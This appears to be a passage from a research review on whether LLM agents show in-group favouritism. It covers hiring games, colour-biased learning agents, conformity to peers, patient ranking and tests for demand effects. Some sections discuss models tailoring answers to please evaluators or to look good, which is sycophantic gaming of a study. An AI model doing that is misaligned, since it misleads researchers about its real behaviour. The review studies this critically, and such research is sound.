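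Together with the fine-tuning by Hu and colleagues, which made the bias stronger, this shows that training can either strengthen or weaken the bias. It doesn't show whether the bias is a real disposition, because training that reduces it could weaken such a disposition but could equally teach a model to stop giving the answer that seems expected.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) looked for the bias inside four models, two versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama. The researchers estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the bias by comparing its signal on a normal prompt with its signal on an altered one. They then replaced the signals on the 1 percent of connections with the largest estimated contributions. This reduced the bias score by 3 to 36 percent, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 10 percent when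 they replaced the same number of random connections. It also damaged the models' grammar, common sense and general ability to predict text, so the researchers had not found a part of the model that produces only the bias.

After the bias-reducing training, GPT-2 Small kept 98 percent of its important connections, while the larger Llama 3 model kept none of those behind its positive sentences about "us". But training Llama 2 on the works of Shakespeare, which had nothing to do with the bias, also replaced 98 percent of the same kind of connections, so a new set of connections is not evidence that a bias has gone.

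Another problem is that the researchers traced the connections using a next-word score that didn't show the expected bias. The score is the probability of positive words minus that of negative words, and in all four models it was slightly higher after the out-group prompts than after the in-group prompts (0.246 versus 0.175 in Llama 2, for example). The expected bias appeared only when the models wrote longer passages, so the connections may have more to do with choosing pleasant words than with favoring "us". Prama and colleagues use "bias" only for a difference in output and don't assume that the models identify with any group.

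### Sorting groups that do not differ

In all these studies, the prompt or the training text contrasts "us" with "them", but a model can also develop a group bias without such a contrast. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can come to see differences between identical groups because they stop exploring too early. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game from this line of research.

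The model plays a consultant who fills 40 vacancies in a fictional town. The 20 kinds of job fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. For each vacancy, the model chooses among four applicants, one from each of the invented villages of Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model doesn't know this.

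Suppose the first Tufa doctor succeeds and the model keeps hiring Tufas as doctors. Nine in ten of them do well, so the results give no reason to try anyone else, and the model never gets evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. The model loses no points by doing this, but it shuts the other villages out of those jobs.

Wu and colleagues measured the sorting with entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If *p*ⱼ is the share of a village's hires that went to job class *j*, the village's entropy is

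*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

With four classes, *H* is 2 when a village's hires are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall into one class. The sorting score is 2 minus the average *H* of the four villages, so a higher score means more sorting. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 random hires rarely split evenly. People scored 0.84, the same as if each village had 70 percent of its hires in one class, 20 percent in another and 10 percent in a third. The leading models averaged 1.39, equivalent to 85 percent in one class and 15 percent in another.

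Newer and larger models sorted more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first, more than eight times the score of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results. This helps when the results contain a real pattern, but here the model is learning from noise.

Making the sampling more random helped little. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent encouraged the models to try other villages, and the scores fell. Information about individuals also helped in a similar task about resettling refugees, where knowing applicants' age and education reduced sorting more than knowing their hair color and tattoo shape.

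The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. For each class of jobs, the first person hired from a village earned the model 1 extra point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Almost every model then spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would, although Gemini remained biased. The bonus may have worked mainly by making variety part of the task, since Belotti and colleagues found that promised payments didn't change models' performance. Rewarding variety could also lead to fewer successful hires if the groups really differed in education or experience.

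### Why demand is an unlikely explanation

The goal set in the hiring prompt is to make as many good hires as possible. The prompt doesn't mention bias, and the model belongs to none of the villages. The model also couldn't have learned from published research that Tufas should be doctors, because the jobs each village ended up with varied about as much between runs as between people.

Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, its assignments varied less from run to run than any other model's, so the village names or the order of the list may have influenced it.

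The prompt's wording could still have encouraged sorting in general. It lists the jobs in four rows, says that jobs "may require different kinds of skills" and identifies applicants only by village. A player might reasonably conclude that the villages have different talents and that the task is to discover them. That player would be interpreting the game rather than guessing the researchers' hypothesis, but a prompt that presented the villages only as places where applicants live might produce less sorting.

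Wu and colleagues also told the models to "be fair", an instruction similar to the push toward equal treatment in de Quidt and colleagues' bounding method. It reduced sorting much less than the bonus did. If the models had been sorting villages to please someone, an open request for fairness should have reduced the sorting more.

Names can bring in stereotypes from the training text, making it hard to tell whether a simulation has produced new ones. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) therefore identified its agents only by numbers and checked that no agent began with a strong association with any job, so any stereotypes that formed later had to come from what happened in the simulation. When the researchers added personal descriptions, models linked data science to a 28-year-old man with glasses, although the description included nothing about his qualifications.

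### Color bias in agents that have never read a word

Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, used agents without language. The agents were neural networks that started with random weights, saw only the pixels of a simple video game, and learned by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). They therefore couldn't guess a hypothesis or remember a famous experiment.

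Eight red agents and eight blue agents collected three kinds of resources and could then interact with each other. The reward depended on how well the two agents' collections matched, not on the agents' own colors. The game multiplied the two agents' amounts of each resource and added the results. If one agent held 3, 1 and 0 units and the other held 2, 0 and 4, the reward was 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 6.

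In the standard version, agents played half their games with their own color and half in mixed groups. To measure bias, the researchers copied an agent, turned off the copy's learning, and let it approach either a red or a blue agent. Early in training, agents preferred their own color. This preference faded as they gained experience with the other color, but it stayed at its maximum if the two colors never met.

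The bias remained very high when a wall separated the groups, even though they could still see each other. It disappeared when the layout made agents interact mostly with the other color. Making the two colors look more alike also reduced it.

This apparent favoritism doesn't require loyalty. The agents had no information that they belonged to a group, and they were rewarded only for their own interactions. A red agent approached other red agents because it had already learned that interacting with them brought rewards. A loyal agent should have kept preferring its own color even when it mostly met the other one. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the result either, since it might have made agents in that layout prefer the other color, and Köster and colleagues found no preference. The bias seems to last only until agents have had enough rewarding experience with each color to learn its value.

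Lack of experience also made it harder for agents to tell individuals apart. In another version, each agent had one distinctive pixel, and interacting with one particular agent of each color froze both partners for longer than usual. When this delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the agent that caused it more readily if it was their own color than if it was the other color. This difference was larger in runs with a stronger group bias, but each of the two conditions had only 13 runs.

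Biased surroundings can have a lasting effect. Agents with equal experience of both colors still interacted more with their own color when the researchers put them among biased agents. In an earlier reinforcement-learning study, *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021), agents trained in more biased communities chose partners by color more often. Color was correlated with partners' behavior in that study, but the agents kept relying on color even when judging partners by their behavior would have worked better.

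These agents and the models in the hiring game generalize from limited experience. This tendency is real and probably not a demand artifact, but uneven experience triggers it rather than group membership. A similar process could contribute to the history effect in Chen's societies, where an agent can see from the log which group has treated it well. Neither this process nor copying can explain favoritism in a single decision with no log.

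## Whether the bias appears in other tasks and in current models

If a model is disposed to favor its own group, the bias should also appear when an agent decides whose answer to believe or how to treat a human. Several studies from 2026 test this or something close to it. Some of their prompts assign roles or labels that could have suggested the result, and many of the models they tested are now old.

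### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues kept the allocation task but changed who was in the other group. Their 64 agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the first condition, the agents formed two groups. In the second, all 64 belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. On each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns. Column 1 was best for the first recipient, and column 7 treated both alike. The three matrices differed in how much the second recipient lost for each point the first gained.

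The table shows the average column chosen. In the last two columns, a lower number means more favoritism toward the in-group agent.

| Loss per point gained | Both recipients from the in-group | One agent from each group | One in-group agent, one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About double | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

On the equal matrix, column 7 gives both recipients 12 points, while column 4 gives the in-group agent 15 and the other agent 9. On the double matrix, column 7 gives both nothing, while column 5 gives the in-group agent 4 points and takes 5 from the other, so the agents favored their group even where this lowered the combined total. The shift was largest on the half matrix, where the extreme columns also give the most points in total, so a preference for larger totals may have contributed. The in-group agent was in the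 top row except when the researchers swapped the rows of the equal matrix, and the favoritism remained after the swap.

The all-agent result has the same weaknesses as other minimal-group experiments on models. The prompt identified the agent's group and both recipients' groups, and stated that the agent would receive no points in that trial. It also included the sentence "Your own final outcome depends on how others allocate points to you." Self-interest could therefore explain the favoritism, a possibility that Rabbie and colleagues tested in people. The agents also kept notes on earlier trials, and their favoritism grew over the run, so some of it may be a response to those trials.

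The favoritism disappeared in the human condition, but it returned on all three matrices when Wang and colleagues led the agents to doubt that the others were really human. A model that treats any two groups as a request to take sides should have favored its own side in the human condition too. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has a group bias and that a learned norm about treating humans well suppresses it.

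But the word "human" is also a cue. A model that tailors its answers to look good would probably avoid shortchanging people in favor of AI agents, and would hold back less when no real person seems likely to lose anything. It's also unclear which group the agents treated as their own, because their profiles described them as boarding-school pupils, not AI systems.

### Whose answer an agent believes

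Favoring one's own group can lead to wrong answers when the other group is right. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a persona, a multiple-choice question and the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. A language model wrote six variants of each persona, from "almost same" to "completely unrelated", and the researchers treated the three closest as the in-group. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

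The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, when one peer was almost the same as the agent and the other was completely unrelated.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 49.8 | 86.1 |

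A correct answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 points, while one from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. When the two peers were about equally similar to the agent, accuracy hardly depended on which one was right (72.9 versus 71.9 percent for GPT-4o). The preference for similar peers persisted when three dissimilar peers outnumbered one similar peer, but hiding the peers' personas reduced it to near zero.

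The effect was much smaller when the agent heard from only one peer. GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3 percent of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B did so 75.5 and 72.6 percent of the time, so it usually followed the peer in both cases. Similarity seems to matter most when an agent has to choose between conflicting answers.

These prompts contain no group names and don't mention loyalty, but the personas could still have encouraged the result. In Lei and colleagues' example, the agent is a software engineer who values logical reasoning, the similar peer is a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone might trust the data scientist more on a factual question. The personas covered many occupations, so the similar peer won't always have been the better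 expert. But an agent playing a character may judge others by that character's values, which a similar peer will usually share. Peers who differed only in hometown or favorite sport would provide a cleaner test.

Lei and colleagues also told agents not to let similarity to a peer affect how they judged an answer. This instruction reduced the bias more than two longer procedures that made the agents reason through both answers. It may have corrected a real bias, but its effect also shows that an explicit request can change the result substantially. Under the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues, this means that demand could explain more of the bias.

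The earlier *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) made the role far more explicit, telling GPT-4o that it was a Republican who believed in fewer government services, or a Democrat who believed in more. GPT-4o then rated twelve political statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). With the Republican role, its average rating of Republican statements rose from −1.53 to 0.90, and its average rating of Democratic statements fell from 2.43 to −0.54.

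Dong and colleagues call the first change in-group bias and the second out-group bias. But a model asked to play a Republican should give Republican answers, so in both cases it was practically following instructions. The changes were much smaller when the prompt contained only the party label or only the belief.

### Siding with other AI systems

Soffer and colleagues' conformity experiment used arbitrary Blue and Green groups, but also groups that a model can belong to without playing a role. They tested AI systems against humans, and the model's own family against GPT models. The experiment covered twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with nine sets of questions on line lengths, factual knowledge and logical deduction.

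The table shows how often the models switched to the majority's wrong answer. Without any labels, they switched in 13.3 percent of trials when answering immediately and in 6.7 percent when reasoning first.

| Groups | In-group majority | Out-group majority | In-group majority, with reasoning | Out-group majority, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
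| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

Models followed peers labeled as their own family more often than they followed unlabeled peers, but the increase of 3.1 points was not statistically significant. One small Llama model conformed unusually often without labels and less often with any label. Excluding it raises the increase to 4.4 points and makes it significant, but this is weak support because the outlier was dropped after the results were seen. Models followed the majority less often when it was labeled as GPT, and this drop was significant. But GPT was the out-group in every case, so the drop could reflect distrust of other families in general or of GPT in particular.

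The labels were explicit, and the prompt called the exercise a "group study", so a model could have inferred that group membership was the point. Soffer and colleagues argue that sycophancy doesn't fit the pattern well. A model trained to agree with people should follow human majorities most closely, but AI majorities had the larger effect. A general tendency to agree also wouldn't explain why the model followed the Green group less than unlabeled peers. These are good arguments against ordinary sycophancy, but they're weaker against the possibility that the model inferred what a study with two groups is meant to show.

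The arbitrary color labels also reduced agreement with outsiders more than real differences between model families did. One might expect the reverse if models identified with their own kind. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may produce something like human group identification or only a shallow association between a label and an expected answer.

Another test suggests that models partly treat labels as information about reliability. When the researchers described the peers as safety-aligned without saying whether the model was, conformity rose from 13.3 to 19.6 percent. When the model had the same credential, conformity was 23.5 percent, a further increase of about 4 points, which is close to the effect of an ordinary in-group label. An in-group majority without the credential did not raise conformity above the unlabeled level, so a reason to distrust the peers outweighed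 the effect of group membership.

### Biases that appear when agents interact

A population could also develop a bias that tests of single agents miss. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game with four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "straight" and "gay". They measured an agent's own preference by its first choice, before it had any memory of earlier games. They then let populations play until nearly all the agents used the same word.

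Some populations amplified their members' preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference although their members started out neutral. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", populations of three settled on "African" in 59.9 percent of runs, populations of 100 in 98.1 percent, and populations of 1,000 almost always.

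The method helps to explain where these biases come from. An agent remembers both players' words from up to five games. With two words, each game has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated large populations from these probabilities. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* moves to memory *k* after playing an agent with memory *j*, then in a very large population

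d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents leaving memory *k*, and the second counts agents arriving at it. Every *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) comes from the choices of individual agents, so the population determines only the order in which memories arise. An agent that looks neutral with an empty memory may favor one word once it has a mixed history. In this sense, the agents already had the bias, but testing them with empty memories couldn't reveal it.

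These results could not have been prompted by group labels, because the agents belonged to no group and the prompt asked the model to predict the choices of "Player 1" in a two-player game. But preferring a word, even one for a social group, is not the same as favoring the group's members. Flint and colleagues therefore show that single-agent tests can miss a collective bias, but not that the bias is related to loyalty.

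Caticha and colleagues did study groups, but they programmed the group bias into their simple learning agents, so the simulations don't show one arising in a population whose members lack it. The outcome depended on how strong and how common the bias was. When all agents had a moderate bias (*b* = 0.5), opinions followed the labels fairly closely (0.60, where 0 is no alignment and 1 is perfect alignment). When about half had a bias twice as strong, trust followed the labels but opinions hardly did (0.03).

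Caticha and colleagues tested whether gpt-5.6-luna changes its opinions and trust in ways similar to these agents. The direction of change matched the theory in 94.7 percent of 550 opinion measurements and 86.0 percent of 712 trust measurements. These results suggest that the model comes to trust agents that agree with it, which could help a group bias spread. The prompts contained no group labels, so the experiment didn't test whether the model has such a bias.

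### Decisions about people

An agent may also treat two groups unequally when it belongs to neither. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four models which of two simulated patients should get priority. In the main test, each patient had twelve numerical fields. Four of these fields tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups but had no bearing on the patient's risk. The prompt never mentioned the groups. It included 80 example patients with risk scores, from which the model could learn which fields mattered.

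The researchers then changed one patient's four group-linked values to what they would have been in the other group, and measured the change in the patient's chance of being chosen. For a simple statistical model fitted to the same 80 examples, the average change was zero. The language models chose the patient with the higher values more often, by 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

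Part of the reason seems to be that models take a higher number as a sign of greater need. The researchers sorted the same values into four categories and showed them either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes:

| Model | Effect with levels | Effect with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

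The difference was statistically clear for every model except DeepSeek. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only about 0.2 points in a test based on real hospital records, where the group-linked fields were unordered categories such as insurance type.

The models also failed to adjust when the fields became useful. DeepSeek's effect was 24 points when the fields predicted nothing and 21 points when they were useful and the statistical model's effect was 23. Both of DeepSeek's effects would look equally suspicious in an audit that recorded only whether the choice changed, but the evidence supported the second.

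No role or group label could have prompted these results, although the numbered levels may have suggested a scale of severity. The model also had no group of its own to favor, so the results show that a recent model can treat two groups differently without in-group favoritism. An engineer who finds unequal treatment in a working system therefore can't assume that group bias caused it.

### Agreement across tasks

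The strongest evidence for a disposition would be that the models most biased in one task are also the most biased in others. None of these studies reports that comparison. They use different models and measures, and some don't assign the agent to a group.

Qwen3 8B is one of the few models that appear in two suitable experiments. It had the largest trust gap of the six models in Lee's simulation, where agents complimented or cooperated with each other. It also sided with similar peers when Lei and colleagues asked it factual questions. These tasks look very different, so this is some evidence of a general tendency. But Lee used arbitrary group names, while Lei and colleagues used detailed personas, so the behavior could have a different cause in each.

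Even within one study, which model shows more bias can depend on the test. On MMLU-Pro, when two peers gave wrong answers and differed as much as possible in their similarity to the model, Qwen3-8B adopted the similar peer's answer 35.5 percentage points more often than the other's, and GPT-4o 20.8 points more often. With only one peer, the gap between similar and dissimilar peers was smaller for Qwen3-8B (2.9 points) than for GPT-4o (7.5 points). A model that follows nearly every peer has little room to show a preference unless two peers disagree.

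Soffer and colleagues come closer to a proper comparison because they tested three kinds of groups on the same twelve models. On average, the models followed the in-group more than the out-group for all three. But the main results are averages across models, and they used the same task each time. A stricter test would be whether the models that most distrust the Green group also most distrust GPT models and give more points to their own side.

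In two very different tasks, models showed less bias when the out-group was human. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested discounted human majorities much less than other out-groups, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' study stopped favoring their own group when the other recipient was human. Both results could come from training that teaches models to respect people. Soffer and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for their result, that models may assume unlabeled participants are human anyway.

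### Older and newer models

None of these studies tests the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and none of the 2026 studies tests any version of Gemini. The most recent models in them, such as gpt-5.6-terra, appear only in experiments that didn't assign the model to a group. The best evidence on favoritism in newer models is still Chen's allocation task, in which gpt-6-astra and two recent Claude models split the points evenly. Bias hasn't fallen steadily in newer models, though, because group names had some of their largest effects on gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra, which are newer than most of the models in the other studies.

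The effects may be weaker in current models on tasks with a right answer. Many of these models reason before they respond, and reasoning removed most of the group effects that Soffer and colleagues found. Lei and colleagues told their agents to give only the answer, so their figures may overstate the bias of a model that reasons first.

Newer models also answer more questions correctly. Lei and colleagues found that, across the 57 subjects of an exam-style test, GPT-4o's bias was stronger where it answered fewer questions correctly by itself (a correlation of −0.70). Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. In their experiment, models with at least 27 billion parameters followed an unlabeled wrong majority in about 7 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the two smallest models. A new model could therefore look less biased on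 an old set of questions simply because the questions are easier for it. To compare generations fairly, researchers would have to give each model questions that are about equally hard for it.

However, in some tasks better models don't treat groups more evenly. In the hiring game that Wu, Liu and colleagues used, newer and larger models sorted identical groups into different jobs more than older ones did. In the patient-ranking test with numbered levels, Qwen3.7-max had the largest effect of the four models, even though it could reason before answering.

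## What a study must show before it claims a disposition

None of the language-model experiments described so far rules out every rival explanation of group bias. Psychologists handled the same problem by changing one suspected cause at a time. Most of their checks also work on LLM agents, but studies of simulated societies need a few more.

| Test | Rival explanation it can remove | Result that counts against a group disposition |
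|---|---|---|
| Leave the study unnamed, name it, or name a different study | The model acts out an experiment that the prompt identifies | Favoritism appears only when the prompt names a minimal-group study |
| Write many paraphrases of the prompt | One phrase produces the effect | The average over all wordings is close to zero |
| Make favoritism costly | The agent sides with its group because it has no other basis for choosing | The in-group gets only half of what the agent gives away |
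| Give familiar recipients new names | The agent repays individuals it recognizes | Favoritism disappears while the group labels are still visible |
| Script a history in which the agent's group favors the other | The agent copies its group | Favoritism reverses completely, even with the labels visible |
| Report refusals for each condition | Refusals remove different answers from the conditions under comparison | Plausible guesses about the missing answers bring the effect to zero |
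| Run the simulation with agents that choose at random | The rules of the simulation create the gap | Random agents produce a gap just as large |
| Test models from several developers | One developer's training causes the effect | Only one developer's models show it |
| Count each society as one observation | A chance event early on spreads through a society | Societies differ so much that their average could be zero |
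| Register predictions in advance | The researcher picked a favorable analysis afterward | The predicted effect does not appear |

Failing a test is evidence against a disposition but doesn't rule one out. A weak group bias might be real even if it disappears when agents must give something up to act on it, and a bias that appears only in one developer's models can still be a disposition of those models.

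### Wording and missing answers

Researchers often run one prompt hundreds of times and calculate a margin of error from the spread of the answers. That margin covers only the variation between runs of that same prompt. Bose describes work by Pagliaro, who tested eleven cognitive biases in eight models and separated the uncertainty due to sampling from the uncertainty due to wording. For most biases, wording contributed more. Many effects were statistically significant when each answer counted as one observation, but not when each wording counted as one.

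Suppose a researcher writes *W* paraphrases and runs each one *n* times. If σ_w is the spread between wordings and σ_r the spread between runs of the same wording, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √(σ_w² / *W* + σ_r² / (*Wn*))

More runs reduce only the error from variation between runs, not the error from variation between wordings. In an invented example, five wordings of a task give label effects of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, for an average of 2. With a thousand runs of each, the usual margin of error, which counts only variation between runs, might be a tenth of a point. If the five wordings are treated as a sample of all the ways to phrase the task, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96. That interval barely excludes zero, and only more wordings would make the estimate more precise.

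Refusals also add uncertainty. Let *r* be the share of trials the model refuses and *m* the average favoritism in the rest, as a share of the points available. Average favoritism over all trials then lies between (1 − *r*)*m* − *r* and (1 − *r*)*m* + *r*. The lower limit assumes that the model would have given everything to the out-group in every refused trial.

In Bose's painters version with the study named, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona, and its favoritism in the trials it answered was at most 0.248. Depending on what it would have done in the refused trials, the average over all trials could be as low as −0.05. If it would have split the points evenly in those trials, the average would still be at least 0.16. With the agreeable persona, it refused only 2.5 percent of the time, and the average must be at least 0.18. The refusals therefore don't show that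 the favoritism is false, but readers need the refusal rates to see how much the average depends on guesses about the refused trials.

### Costs and histories

Losing points may not matter to a model that can't spend them. A better test would make favoritism interfere with the goal in the prompt. For example, an agent that has to finish a job could choose between a helper from its own group that is right 60% of the time and one from the other group that is right 80% of the time. An agent that still picked its own group's helper would be less likely to finish the job the prompt assigned.

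A study of loyalty must test whether agents will give something up to stay or leave, because what they say they would do can differ from what they do. In one of Chen's experiments with three teams, another team excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's team for five rounds. When asked, no agent on gpt-4.1 or gpt-6-astra said it would leave. When Chen let agents leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points, every agent on both models did so. The offer alone doesn't explain this, because on 13 of 15 models no agent gave up points to leave when nothing bad had happened.

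The scripted histories also need to show the labels, which Chen hid. For example, an agent might show 7 points of favoritism toward its own group after a history in which each group favors itself, and −3 after one in which its own group favors the other. The average of 2 points would be the part that copying doesn't explain, provided neither score had reached the end of the scale.

### Rules, societies and predictions

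Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a simulation's results can depend more on who meets whom, in what order and with what starting information than on the agents themselves. They complain that researchers often present a few striking transcripts, say little about how much the runs varied, and rarely compare the results with a simple baseline.

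Agents that choose at random provide one baseline, which isn't always zero. In the hiring game that Wu, Liu and colleagues used, random hiring scored 0.25 for sorting. A second baseline would use simple agents like Lee's, programmed with the bias the model shows in a single decision. If the language models showed a larger trust gap than these agents, it would mean their bias grew as they interacted.

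Agents in the same society also share a history, so their choices are not independent. If a society has *k* agents and the correlation between their choices is ρ, *N* choices carry about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With eight societies of eight agents and a correlation of 0.5, 64 choices count as about 14 independent ones. Chen avoids the problem by reducing each society to one number, but this leaves only four to eight observations per condition.

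Registering predictions matters most when a study makes many comparisons. Chen ran 1,115 significance tests on individual models. If none of the effects existed, a 5 percent threshold would still produce about 56 false positives, so Chen adjusted the tests jointly. To claim that an effect was absent, Chen required the data to rule out a difference of more than one point in either direction. A nonsignificant result would not be enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect.

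A researcher can depart from parts of a plan. Bose wrote down measures and human benchmarks for 14 effects before collecting data and planned to combine direction and size into one replication score. After seeing the results, Bose dropped the score because it hid the differences between the effects. The released plan still includes the score, so readers can judge the change.

### Demand bounds for a label effect

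Researchers can apply the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues to a label effect if their messages name a recipient rather than the teams. The same messages can then be used whether or not the prompt shows the team names. For example, if A5 is in the agent's group, one version of the prompt could add that the researchers expect agents to give A5 more than usual, and another could add that the researchers expect them to give A5 less.

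The numbers in this table are invented. They are average points of favoritism toward A5 when an agent divides ten points between A5 and A8.

| Condition (invented data) | Told to expect less for A5 | No message | Told to expect more for A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team names shown | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Team names hidden | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Without a message, the label effect is 4.6 − 0.1 = 4.5 points. The bounds are

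lower limit = 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1

upper limit = 5.4 − (−0.8) = 6.2

Zero lies outside the interval, so if the method's assumptions hold, demand can't account for the whole effect. The averages also have sampling error. If each has a standard error of 0.25, the lower limit has a standard error of about 0.35, and subtracting twice that from the limit still leaves 1.4 points.

The result depends on how strongly the model reacts to the messages. Here the downward message lowers favoritism by 1.6 points when the names are visible, and the upward message raises it by 0.8 when they are hidden. The lower limit is the label effect minus the sum of these shifts, so the interval excludes zero only if the label effect exceeds 2.4 points. The typical label effect in Chen's study was about 2 points when agents could keep points for themselves, so with shifts this large its interval would include zero.

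Language models may react to these messages far more strongly than people do. A model that treats each message as an order might show favoritism of −7 after the downward message and 9 after the upward one when the names are shown, and −8 and 8 when they are hidden. The interval would then run from −15 to 17, too wide to be useful. This result would show that the model follows explicit requests, but not that it treats team names as a request. A researcher could try weaker messages, such as a passing remark in a longer description of the project, to see whether the interval narrows. But the method also requires the messages to outweigh the hidden cues, and a message that is too weak may not.

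The method assumes that a push toward A5 never reduces what A5 gets, but a model might treat the push as a sign of a bias test and overcorrect. Most models in Lee's simulations showed less bias after a push toward it. In the invented example, if the upward message reduced favoritism from 4.6 to 2.0 with the names shown, the upper limit would be 2.8, which is an obvious warning because it is below the measured effect of 4.5. If the downward message instead raised favoritism to 6.0, the lower limit would be 5.1 and would wrongly look like proof of a large effect. Researchers should therefore publish all six averages as well as the interval.

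### Two studies against the list

Chen denies that agents have a fixed bias toward their own group, while Wang and colleagues call the bias intrinsic. The table compares their main allocation experiments against the ten tests.

| Test | Chen | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Study unnamed, named and wrongly named | No comparison | No comparison |
| Many paraphrases | Four wordings, reported separately | No, but three payoff matrices |
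| Cost to the decider | Yes | No |
| New names for familiar recipients | Yes | No |
| Scripted counter-norm | Yes, with labels hidden | No |
| Refusals by condition | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random-choice agents | No | No |
| Several developers | Two, but 15 of 18 models from OpenAI | No, gpt-4o-mini |
| Society as the unit | Yes | No, allocation choices |
| Predictions in advance | Five robustness checks | None reported |

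Chen's tests deal well with reputation, copying and chance, but Chen didn't compare named and unnamed prompts or try to put bounds on the size of demand effects. These omissions weaken the claim that models "act out" group membership when giving is free.

Wang and colleagues also had agents choose between two members of the same group, a useful baseline that the list doesn't capture. Those choices stayed near the middle column, so a general preference for the first recipient can't explain the shift toward the in-group. This is good evidence that the group labels changed what the agents did, but calling the bias "intrinsic" requires evidence that it persists when the task, wording or payoffs change.

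### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers who find favoritism in LLM agents may claim that the model has this tendency, that people have it, or that agents doing real work will show it. The ten tests mainly assess the first claim. A model could have a strong group bias that people lack, and agents doing real work could split into groups because of a scheduling rule even if none of them is biased.

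To support a claim about people, researchers need to compare the model with people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways to do this. In one, heuristic validation, researchers check that a model reproduces some human results and then treat its answers to related questions as if people had given them. Hullman and colleagues think this is useful for exploratory research, such as choosing which version of an experiment to run, but argue that it is not enough to confirm a hypothesis because it can't rule out systematic errors.

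Cui and colleagues used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. If a single model had both rates, it would be about equally likely to produce a significant result whether or not people showed the effect, so we could learn almost nothing about people from its significant results.

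The alternative is statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to correct a larger simulated one. In its simplest form, a model *f* predicts the answers of *N* people from their descriptions *X*, and researchers also collect real answers *Y* from *n* others:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *f*(*X*ⱼ))

The first term averages the predictions, and the second corrects that average by the average error among the real participants. Suppose a model predicts an average of 3.0 points of favoritism for 1,000 people. For 100 real participants, it predicts an average of 2.8, but they show 1.2. The correction is −1.6, so the estimate is 1.4.

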